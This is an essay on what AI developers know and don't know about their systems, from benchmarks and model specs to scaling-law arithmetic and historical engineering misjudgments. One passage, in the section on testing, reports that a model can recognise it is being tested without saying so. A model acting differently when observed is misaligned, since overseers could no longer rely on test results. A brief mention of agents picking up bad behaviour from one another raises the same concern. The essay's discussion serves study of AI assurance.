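Designers could fully understand how a model works and still not know what a good model is. To write requirements for an aircraft's flying qualities, engineers had to find something they could measure, show that it matched pilots' opinions, and set limits that a designer could work to. For some purposes, AI developers have criteria at least as clear. They can run a program's tests to see whether it passes, and they can verify a mathematical proof with proof-checking software. Words such as "intelligent", "helpful" and "safe" are much harder to turn into measurable requirements.

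Practitioners usually measure intelligence with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark is valid if it measures what its makers claim. Arithmetic word problems, for instance, also test reading, so a model with a low score may not be bad at arithmetic. For *Measuring what Matters* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About half the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their makers had not clearly defined. Only 16% of the benchmark studies used statistical tests to compare models.

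Even when questions are clear, developers have to decide what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every variant right on each of four tries, the average fell to 85.8%.

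If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a designer can at least see where to work.

The scores are weaker evidence about easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. But they do show how much depends on the criterion used to judge a model. A 97% success rate may be excellent for brainstorming but would be unacceptable for an aeroplane's controls.

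OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, is the nearest thing to a specification for helpfulness. Apart from an overview, its 2025 version consisted mostly of direct instructions to the model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

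Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users is basically the same, and he still reads the five values as rules of action. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do in a hard case.

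Still, the wording is far from a measurable requirement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. This resembles pilots' early requests for an aeroplane that was responsive and unsurprising. Aviation researchers later translated those words into distances and forces, while OpenAI has moved slightly away from measurable terms.

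Specifications for language models have a reason to be vaguer than those for 1930s aeroplanes, since pilots all did roughly similar things with an aeroplane, while people use the same language model for tax returns, bereavement and computer code. A model can also process a written specification and apply it, which a wing can't, so a developer can train a model to follow a vague instruction without first turning it into numbers. Nothing in Vincenti's five cases is quite like this. But someone still has to judge whether the model followed the instruction well, and if the instruction is vague, the standard for judging is vague too.

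Safety raises the same difficulty. Testers can count how often a model gives out instructions for making a weapon, and a company can set a limit on that number. But the count doesn't cover harms that nobody has listed.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine-learning researchers have argued about how well they need to understand their methods. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper at the field's largest conference. He granted that alchemy worked, since alchemists had helped to develop metallurgy, dyes and glass. But they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems used in health care or public debate. He wanted researchers to run simple experiments more often, to show why their methods work.

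One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a rescaling step that made networks much easier to train. Its inventors said it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable during training, and many practitioners repeated this explanation. Rahimi said it lacked evidence.

Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, publicly disagreed, arguing that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before most of the theory of flight. He also warned that researchers had once abandoned working neural networks for more than a decade, partly because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees.

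Later events gave both Rahimi and LeCun some support. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology deliberately made the inputs to each layer unstable after batch normalisation. The networks still trained about as well, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. This was the kind of experiment Rahimi had asked for. LeCun's prediction that progress wouldn't have to wait for theory has held up very well. The companies that build today's models have no general theory of deep learning, yet their models now prove famous mathematical conjectures.

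The label "alchemy" also seems less fair now than in 2017. Practitioners now rely heavily on parameter variation. Durand and Lesley used the same method, and their work is not called alchemy. Practitioners can also explain some settings, such as how the step size should change with a network's width.

LeCun's history is less reassuring about forecasts. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, but engineers couldn't calculate the greatest possible efficiency of such an engine until they had the theory that Sadi Carnot began in 1824. In modern terms, that limit is

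1 − T_cold/T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. If an engine takes in heat at 150°C and gives off waste heat at 30°C, it can turn at most 1 − 303/423, or 28%, of the heat into work. Before this theory, a skilled engineer could improve an engine year after year without knowing how much improvement remained possible. AI practitioners are in a similar position today, because they have no formula for the most that a given way of training could achieve.

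### Can testing replace understanding?

Rahimi's worry about health care has a more exact counterpart in safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask what would justify confidence that a system will almost never fail dangerously. They argue as follows:

1. Critical systems have to be extremely reliable, typically with less than one failure in a billion demands.
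2. Testing alone can't establish this.
3. So engineers also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it.
4. Developers arrive at machine-learning systems by experiment, and their inner workings are too opaque for that kind of understanding.
5. Nobody can therefore justify such confidence in a machine-learning component by itself.

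A short calculation supports the claim about testing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about

n = 3/p

tests. For one failure in a thousand, that means 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. For one in a billion, it means three billion. The tests must also resemble real use, and every change to the system weakens the earlier evidence.

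People have made many technologies reliable by trying them out, without knowing how they worked. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. This is consistent with Bloomfield and Rushby's view that testing is enough for everyday risks. A trial with a few thousand patients can show that a serious side effect is rare, but not that it happens less than once in a billion doses. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept learning from a new technology's failures, as long as people can recover from them.

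Popular language models receive billions of requests, so companies could in principle collect enough cases. But they would also have to recognise every failure, which they can't always do without an agreed definition of "safe". Unlike aspirin, a model can also register that it is being tested, and the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it can do so without mentioning it. If it behaves differently as a result, good test results may be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

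Bloomfield and Rushby published the current version of their argument in June 2025, before the recent work on neurons. That work weakens their claim that machine-learning systems are opaque, but it falls far short of their standard. A description that identifies a neuron's activity with 95% accuracy is useful to a researcher, but it can't help show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands.

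Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler systems that can block dangerous actions, so that safety doesn't depend on understanding the AI. This works best when the simpler system can detect danger by itself. In a self-driving car it often can't, because it also needs machine learning to detect other vehicles. They therefore accept that engineers will also have to make the AI components more trustworthy.

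### How much of each kind practitioners have

The table applies Vincenti's six kinds of knowledge to practitioners who build large language models. The ratings are rough because each kind covers many different things.

| Kind of knowledge | What practitioners know | What they don't know | How fully they have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental design concepts | How training works, and the usual layout of a transformer | How the parts of a trained model together produce its behaviour | Well for training, partly for the trained model |
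| Criteria and specifications | Clear measures for tasks such as programming and formal proof | Measurable requirements for "helpful", "safe" or "intelligent" | Poorly, outside narrow tasks |
| Theoretical tools | Probability, optimisation, and rules for adjusting some settings with size | A general theory of what networks learn, or of the limits of training | Partly |
| Quantitative data | How loss changes with model size, training text and computation | How most abilities will change as the loss falls | Well for loss, poorly for abilities |
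| Practical considerations | How to keep a large training run going and rescue it when it fails | Why many of the tricks work | Well, though much of it is unwritten or secret |
| Design instrumentalities | How to plan small experiments and use them to choose a large model | How to tell reliably which research ideas are worth trying | Well for routine design, partly for research |

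## Which changes in AI have been radical, and whether the next will be

Practitioners know a good deal about how to train a transformer and how its loss will change with size. How long this knowledge stays useful depends on how often the design changes and at which level. The field has replaced its methods several times since the 1970s, so there is a record to examine.

Vincenti's levels for aeroplanes need some adjustment for AI, where three are enough. The first is the whole system, which consists of models, software tools and people arranged to do a job. The second is the training process, which sets the weights. The third is the network, which is the architecture, including components such as attention.

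### Six changes

The move from hand-written rules to trained networks was radical at all three levels. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for blood infections. They interviewed doctors and wrote several hundred rules, each linking findings about a patient to a conclusion, with a number for how strongly the findings supported it. Another part of the program combined the results. Whoever wrote a rule could say why it was there, so the builders knew MYCIN's operational principle in Polanyi's full sense. Nobody can give such reasons for the weights of a trained network.

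Some knowledge remained useful even after this change. Practitioners still use the same probability theory. They also still use blind evaluation, as specialists did in 1979 when they rated recommendations from MYCIN and human doctors without knowing which were which. But skill in interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules lost most of its value. Frank Rosenblatt had already built a neural network in the late 1950s, but for decades most of the field had little reason to expect that large ones would work well, so anyone who built one had no presumption of success.

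Until 2017 the usual neural network for language was recurrent, meaning that it read a text one token at a time and updated a fixed-size summary at each step. The most successful kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory) of 1997, used small gates to control what entered the summary and what stayed in it. A transformer uses attention instead, so during training the computer can process a whole passage at once. Attention is a different principle for carrying information through a text, so the change was radical at the level of the network.

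The training process hardly changed. Practitioners still measured the loss and followed its slope. Several components also came from older designs. Translation researchers had added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting the weights, dates from the same year. Henderson and Clark might well have called much of this architectural change. Knowledge about gates and about training a network through long chains of steps lost its value for a while. Some of it is useful again because hybrid models such as Kimi K3 replace much of their attention with a running summary.

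DeepMind's 2022 finding that models should be smaller and train on more text was normal design at every level. It corrected the proportions of a known design, as an aircraft designer might after better wind-tunnel tests, without changing the components or how they connect.

Mixtures of experts are a new component in an otherwise familiar network. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put layers of experts between the layers of an LSTM. Other researchers later used the idea in transformers, so the component remained in use even as LSTMs fell out of use. Practitioners did lose one measured relationship. They couldn't estimate the computation each token needs from the number of parameters, as they can in an ordinary network, so they had to fit new scaling laws. They also had to prevent a new fault, in which the router sends nearly every token to a few experts.

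Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed how models were trained but not the design of the network. In January 2025 DeepSeek described taking the base version of its V3 model and rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, without showing it how to reason. Earlier training had rewarded models for predicting what somebody wrote. During the new training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its score on a competition for strong American school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. Everything practitioners knew about building the network still applied, and some of the learning methods dated from the early 1990s. But the loss on ordinary text became a poorer guide to what a model could do, and a model's score now also depended on how long it could reason before answering.

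The most recent change is to use many agents together. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem this way, showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down even when the motion starts out smooth. According to company figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents had their proof after about 88 hours, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Each agent may be an ordinary model, but practitioners can't predict from one model's behavior how a great many will divide up a problem, or whether they will pick up bad behavior from one another.

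| Change | Whole system | Training process | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to trained networks | Radical | Radical | Radical |
| Recurrent networks to transformers | Same | Nearly the same | Radical |
| Rebalancing size and text | Same | New proportions | New proportions |
| Mixtures of experts | Same | Small adjustments | New component |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | New way of reaching an answer | Radical | Same |
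| Teams of agents | Radical | Mostly the same | Same |

### Which level matters for a forecast

A network designer and someone who selects training text could disagree about whether the transformer was radical, just as a pendulum maker and a clock-face maker could disagree about quartz. A forecaster should look at the level of design that determines what is being forecast. The network is the right level for forecasting how much memory a long text will need. The training process and the whole system seem to matter more for forecasting what systems will be able to do and whether they will do it safely.

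Some evidence supports this. People use the hybrid models that Raschka counted for the same purposes as ordinary transformers, and models with the same training text and loss tend to have similar abilities. DeepSeek, on the other hand, kept the same network and greatly improved its performance by changing what it rewarded.

All these models are neural networks that learned from similar text, so the evidence can't show that the network's plan never matters. It clearly matters for some forecasts about safety. For instance, Cammarata's experiments suggest that people's ability to inspect future models may depend on it.

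### How much progress came from large steps

Even if radical changes are rare, they might account for most of the progress. Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same loss as an old one. By an earlier estimate, language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines where this gain came from.

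They first took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time, to see how much more computation it needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave only a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM. A forecaster who multiplies the published benefits of many small improvements will therefore tend to overestimate their combined effect.

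That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a formula to each. With C for computation, and 1.9 as the loss that no model can avoid, they found

transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows. To match the loss of a transformer that used C operations, an LSTM needs computation in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was about eightfold at a loss that small models could reach and 29-fold at a lower one.

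They then extended the curves to the computation of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. There the estimated gain over an LSTM was 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, the shares come from their logarithms. The two largest changes together account for 88%.

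Radical steps can't be credited with all of the 88% of progress, because the rebalancing was normal design. The rebalancing's share is also probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its gain of 3.7 using DeepMind's published values for the Chinchilla formula, but Besiroglu and colleagues had found those values to be wrong. The corrected values give a gain of about 2.4 for the same amount of computation. This doesn't affect the combined gain from the two changes, which comes from comparing well-proportioned transformers with LSTMs. It does move some of the credit from the rebalancing to the transformer, whose share rises to about 78%.

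The transformer's share also depends on how much computation people use. At the 2017 level, its advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold. That advantage grew mainly because companies kept building larger transformers, which was normal design. The radical change made the later gains possible, but it took years of normal design to achieve them, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the result. At the smallest scale in the study, all the improvements combined, including estimates from other research for better data and tokens, come to less than 100-fold.

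The figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate assumes more than ten thousand times as much computation. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, with the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the rebalancing would still account for most of the total in each case. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning. Following an older guide to training them gave a loss of 6.5, and leaving out one of its recommendations lowered it to 5.9.

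Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend more on fundamentally new architectures than on refinements. Their evidence supports this only weakly, because it includes only one change of architecture and ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning was used for reasoning models. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training computation, and that move did not change the architecture.

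*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but explains it differently. Researchers may have found methods that help mainly at large scale because companies were increasing their computation and wanted such methods. If growth in computation slowed, researchers might look for methods that work better at a fixed scale, and progress might slow less than the curves suggest.

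A result that matters more for forecasting is that a design can look unimpressive in small experiments and still be far better at full size. Practitioners choose between designs mostly by running small experiments, so this standard method of normal design could lead them to reject the next radical design.

Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. As mixture-of-experts models are scaled up, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Extending the first trend, even for decades, wouldn't show whether next year's methods will be better than this year's.

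### The assumption that present methods will last

AI safety researchers have their own version of the normal-design assumption. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who was then working on how to make AI systems do what people intend, described "prosaic AI", a system that could do whatever people can do but that developers would build without any qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought there was a reasonable chance of this, meaning more than 10%, and argued that it should be the main focus of safety research.

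Christiano assumed less than Vincenti's normal designers do. He expected powerful systems to use learning algorithms and a lot of computation, but he listed the architecture and the method of adjusting the weights among the details that might change. In Vincenti's terms, he held the operational principle of training fixed and left the normal configuration open. The transformer appeared a year later and did not contradict his assumption. He also thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train such a system, but for several years most progress came from predicting text.

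He also argued against waiting until the design was known. Suppose the best safety method depends on some unknown detail, and the most likely possibility has a 50% chance. Researchers who prepare for that possibility will be right half the time, so knowing the answer in advance would at most double the value of their work. In general, the factor is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. The argument works well when researchers can list the possibilities and one is much more likely than the rest. If p is only 5%, the limit rises to 20, and with a truly radical design, nobody may have thought of the right possibility.

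Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use "normal" in a different sense in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their claim is mostly about AI's effects rather than its design, so a system with a radically new design could be normal technology in their sense, while a slightly improved transformer that escaped people's control would not be.

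### Arguments for a break

Several well-known researchers think that present methods will not lead to systems with the full range of human abilities. LeCun, who defended machine learning against the charge of alchemy, has long said this about language models. One of his arguments is a calculation. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

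(1 − e)^n

With one such error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost no chance. LeCun wants to replace language models with systems that learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are a dead end. In his view, they learn what people have said, while an intelligent system needs its own goals and must keep learning from the results of its actions. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods that rely on computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people read the essay as support for ever larger language models, but Sutton thinks those models also rely on human knowledge, because their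 training text contains so much of it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing company, told Patel two months later that an age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He expected current methods to keep improving without reaching the goal, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. He compared the models to a student who has become very good at competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice, but who will probably have a less successful career than one who did well after 100 hours.

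Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made the most radical prediction. In "Foom & Doom", a pair of essays from 2025, he argued that a fairly simple learning method, similar to the human brain's, is still undiscovered and will eventually overtake language models. His main evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without any earlier text to learn from. He also expects that much of what researchers learn about making language models safe won't apply to the new systems.

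Many other researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked about scaling up current approaches, 76% of those who answered said it was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

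The survey is weak evidence for a radical break. A respondent could expect scaling alone to fail but think a few more changes like mixtures of experts would be enough. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning for reasoning, then only a few months old, counted as a current approach. Using the survey to argue that practitioners can't foresee future systems is also inconsistent, because the argument relies on their predictions about those systems.

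Engineers had a better reason to give up propellers for very fast aircraft, because aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would lose efficiency near the speed of sound. Constant calls this kind of predicted failure a presumptive anomaly. LeCun's calculation also derives a future failure of the present design from stated premises, but the premise that a model can never recover from an error comes from no established theory and is false of current systems. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote 130 billion tokens, about as much as a million books. If each token had a one-in-a-billion chance of introducing a fatal error, their chance of success under LeCun's formula would have been less than one in 10^56. They succeeded because most of what they wrote could be wrong or useless without spoiling the proof.

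LeCun could fairly reply that the formula describes a language model by itself, not a team of agents that can discard bad attempts. But then the limit applies to only one level of the design, so it can't support a forecast about the whole system.

Sutton and Byrnes reason from what people and animals can do. The brain shows that a better way of learning is possible, as birds showed that flight was possible, but it doesn't show that current methods will fail. Sutskever's claim about generalisation is an observation about existing models and may well be correct. There is no theory of how well networks must generalise, so nobody can calculate whether further training will close the gap.

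Scaling laws come closer to giving a calculated limit. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that even an unlimited model with unlimited text would have a loss of about 1.82, only 8% below Chinchilla's. But this limit comes from a fit to small models and applies only to predicting one kind of text, so it doesn't show that language models were nearly finished in 2022. Models have become far more capable since then, partly through training with a different objective. All of these arguments are expectations, some of them well informed, and none amounts to a presumptive anomaly.

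### What systems did in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers.

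How much this counts against the sceptics depends on how Claude is built, and Anthropic has published little about that. In August the company had announced progress on a related problem, which Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* attributes to an unreleased research version of its large language model. OpenAI (2026) attributes its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry to a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and none of these accounts describes how the network is built.

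The companies' own descriptions suggest that these systems are language models trained with reinforcement learning, working alone or in teams. If so, present methods have achieved much more than most sceptics expected in 2025. But a company could call its system a language model even if it contained an important new component, and it wouldn't want competitors to know about that component. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a radical change has already happened.

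The human contribution also varied. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a system that included a very good mathematician, Alpöge, as well as Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which took a single prompt each.

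The proof is strong evidence that such systems can sustain a long argument. It is harder to say whether they can produce new ideas, which is closer to what Byrnes doubted. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody has yet understood the 17 million lines well enough to say which it contains. The unit distance result is easier to judge, because the model solved a problem about points in a plane with tools from algebraic number theory that specialists in geometry hadn't expected to be relevant.

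Sutskever's complaint has held up better than LeCun's calculation. Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning unusually well because they are the subjects in which a computer can most easily check an answer. Williams points out that a model which can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

### How likely another radical change is

The past gives a rough rate. In 2012 a trained network won the main image-recognition competition by a wide margin, and since then there have been three changes that were radical at some level: transformers, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and teams of agents. If such changes arrive at random at r per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

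1 − e^(−rt)

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not LeCun's error rate. Three changes in 14 years give an r of about 0.21, so the chance is 47% over three years and more than 99% over thirty.

The result is very different for the operational principle of training, which practitioners have changed once in the roughly forty years since hand-written rules were at their height. That rate gives a 7% chance of another change within three years and a 53% chance within thirty. A rate based on a single event is little more than a guess, and it may rise now that AI systems do some of the research. Some of the critics' own proposals would not count as changes of this kind. LeCun's proposed replacement for language models, for example, would still be a neural network whose weights a computer adjusts step by step to reduce an error.

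## Why knowledge of one design may fail for another

If the way AI systems learn has roughly an even chance of changing in principle within thirty years, it matters how much of practitioners' knowledge would survive the change. The argument that little of it would survive runs as follows:

1. Design data hold for the configuration on which engineers measured them.
2. A radical design changes that configuration, or the principle behind it.
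3. Without a theory that covers both designs, engineers have no grounds for carrying data from one to the other.
4. So data from present designs can't support forecasts about a radically different one.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise is too strict, since nobody would collect data that held only for the object tested. Durand and Lesley tested model propellers so that designers could use the results for full-sized ones. Spinardi and Slayton quote John Downer, who studies how aviation regulators judge safety, as saying that reliability assessments of new airliners also rely heavily on data from earlier, different ones. But Downer adds that this works only because manufacturers change so little at a time and wait until new technologies have been proven elsewhere, for instance in military aircraft. It is safer to say that data hold for a range of designs similar to the one measured,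 and that engineers need tests or theory to find out how wide the range is.

One objection to the second premise is that a radical design seldom changes everything. The first jet engines used the same general type of compressor as the superchargers that fed extra air to piston engines, according to a history published by NASA (2023). Data about a part that stays the same may well remain useful, but it is hard to know which parts those are. For example, Kasper's gap mechanism looked the same in a proximity aligner, but its function there was much more demanding.

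People often generalise successfully without a theory, which counts against the third premise. If a pattern has survived several changes of design, it deserves some trust at the next change, even if nobody can explain it. For example, as computation grows, the loss of LSTMs and of transformers falls along the same kind of curve, but at different rates. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a thousandfold increase in computation removes 37% of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 47% of a transformer's. Someone who knew only LSTMs could have predicted the shape of the transformer's curve but not its steepness.

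Engineers can also get a new design wrong even when they have a theory that covers both it and the old one.

### Buckingham's calculation

In the early 1920s the US Army's Air Service wanted to know whether jets could compete with propellers. Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, analysed a scheme he considered one of the most obvious, in which a piston engine compresses air, fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas rushes out of a nozzle. The laws of mechanics and thermodynamics apply to both this device and a propeller, so Buckingham could compare the two in *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes* (1923) without building anything.

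Buckingham calculated how much fuel a jet and a propeller would each burn to do the same useful work. His figures imply that the jet would need about ten times as much fuel as the propeller at 100 miles per hour, five times as much at 200, four at 250 and three at 350. He took 250 as the highest speed then in prospect. The jet's engine and compressor would also weigh at least 50% more than an ordinary engine of the same power and have about twice as many moving parts. He did not see "any prospect whatever" that such a jet would be of practical value, even for military purposes.

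The jet was wasteful because it threw a small amount of air backward very fast. Of the energy that goes into speeding up the air, the share that pushes the aeroplane forward is roughly

2V/(V + V_jet)

where V is the aeroplane's speed and V_jet is the speed at which the gas leaves the nozzle. Buckingham's gas left at about a mile per second, or 3,600 miles per hour. The useful share is therefore 13% at 250 miles per hour and 24% at 500.

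Buckingham's arithmetic was sound, but it depended on conditions that later designers changed. He assumed that a propeller would turn 70% of its engine's power into useful work at any speed, but propellers lose efficiency as their blades approach the speed of sound. If his figures are extended to 500 miles per hour, his jet would burn about 2.2 times as much fuel as an engine driving a propeller that was still 70% efficient. If the propeller had lost half its efficiency, the two would burn nearly the same amount. He also assumed air pressure at sea level, while Frank Whittle, who later designed Britain's first jet engine, had high altitudes in mind, where, as NASA explains, the cold air makes a jet engine more efficient.

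Another such assumption was that a jet needed a piston engine to drive its compressor. Buckingham thought a lighter rotary compressor was useless because it couldn't compress the air enough, and fuel consumption rises when compression is low. But in his own table for 250 miles per hour, a jet that compresses the air threefold burns only about 20% more fuel than one that compresses it tenfold. The first jet engines to fly had low compression, and a turbine in the hot gas drove the compressor, so they needed no piston engine.

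NASA treats the report as typical of expert opinion at the time. Buckingham was more careful than his reputation suggests. He limited his verdict to the scheme he had analysed, and warned that after a radical change in the method of propulsion "other things are not equal". He wrote that a device that multiplied the jet's thrust about four times without using more fuel would change his mind. He discussed other possible improvements, but not replacing the piston engine with a turbine.

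Buckingham therefore had the theory that the third premise requires, but not the design. Engineers can use a theory to predict how a particular jet engine will perform, but someone first has to specify the engine, and with a radical design nobody may yet be able to do that.

### The 1940 committee

In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that the gas turbine "could hardly be considered a feasible application to airplanes", mainly because of its weight. The committee put the lowest achievable weight at about 13 to 15 pounds per horsepower, when aircraft piston engines weighed about 1.1. SoftInWay's *Gas Turbine Technology in Aircraft Propulsion* (2015) quotes the committee's sentence to show how far the technology has come.

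A jet aeroplane had already flown in Germany the previous August, in secret. Whittle's W-1 engine flew in May 1941. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost* (1982), it weighed 623 pounds, produced 850 pounds of thrust and drove its aeroplane at 334 miles per hour. A jet has no shaft whose power one can measure, but its useful horsepower in flight is

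thrust in pounds × speed in miles per hour / 375

If the W-1 kept its full thrust at 334 miles per hour, it produced 757 horsepower and weighed about 0.8 pounds per horsepower. The committee's figure was more than 15 times too high.

The calculation also shows that pounds per horsepower was a poor measure for the new engine. At 30 miles per hour on the runway, the same W-1 delivers only 68 horsepower and weighs about 9 pounds per horsepower. A piston engine's rating doesn't depend on the aeroplane's speed in this way, so engineers used to piston engines had little reason to question the measure.

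The committee, however, was mainly answering a question about ships rather than aircraft. The US Navy had asked for its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940). Two naval officers, Simpson and Sawyer (1950), recount in *The Prospects of Gas Turbines in Naval Propulsion* that the committee studied the matter for almost two years and then recommended a development programme, including a test turbine that could run continuously at 1,500°F. The committee was therefore optimistic about gas turbines for ships, and the officers thought later events had proved it right.

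The estimate probably came from turbines built for use on land. Industrial gas turbines weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, and McCutcheon (2023), in *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, says that knowledge of them discouraged Army planners from using turbines in aircraft. Industrial turbines are heavy partly because they have to last. According to Simpson and Sawyer, an aircraft turbine in 1950 needed to last only 500 hours, which ship and locomotive builders had been unwilling to accept. The two officers proposed using aircraft-type turbines to give a destroyer extra power for its rare bursts of speed, and considered 2 pounds per horsepower a cautious estimate of their weight. The committee's data were good for turbines built to one set of design criteria, but the committee applied them to aircraft, where the criteria were different.

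Other engineers at the time were more hopeful. Nine weeks after the committee reported, the aircraft maker Jack Northrop offered the US Navy a turbine to drive a propeller. McCutcheon reports that Northrop expected the engine to produce 2,000 horsepower and weigh about 2,500 pounds without the gearing, or 1.25 pounds per horsepower, and was willing to guarantee 2 pounds per horsepower. His weight estimate was much closer than the committee's, but development took years and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the engine was obsolete before it could fly.

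### Bridges that outgrew their builders' experience

Engineers' knowledge of a design can fail even when the design isn't radical. In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of famous bridge collapses. Engineers had kept making a familiar form longer, lighter or more slender because earlier versions had succeeded, until an effect that had never mattered before brought a bridge down. The American engineer Henry Petroski later developed this argument in several books.

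| Bridge | Collapse | Effect that earlier designers could mostly neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | Sideways twisting of long iron girders |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | The force of the wind on a tall, narrow structure |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | Buckling of very large steel struts under the bridge's own weight |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | Movement of a light, narrow deck in the wind |

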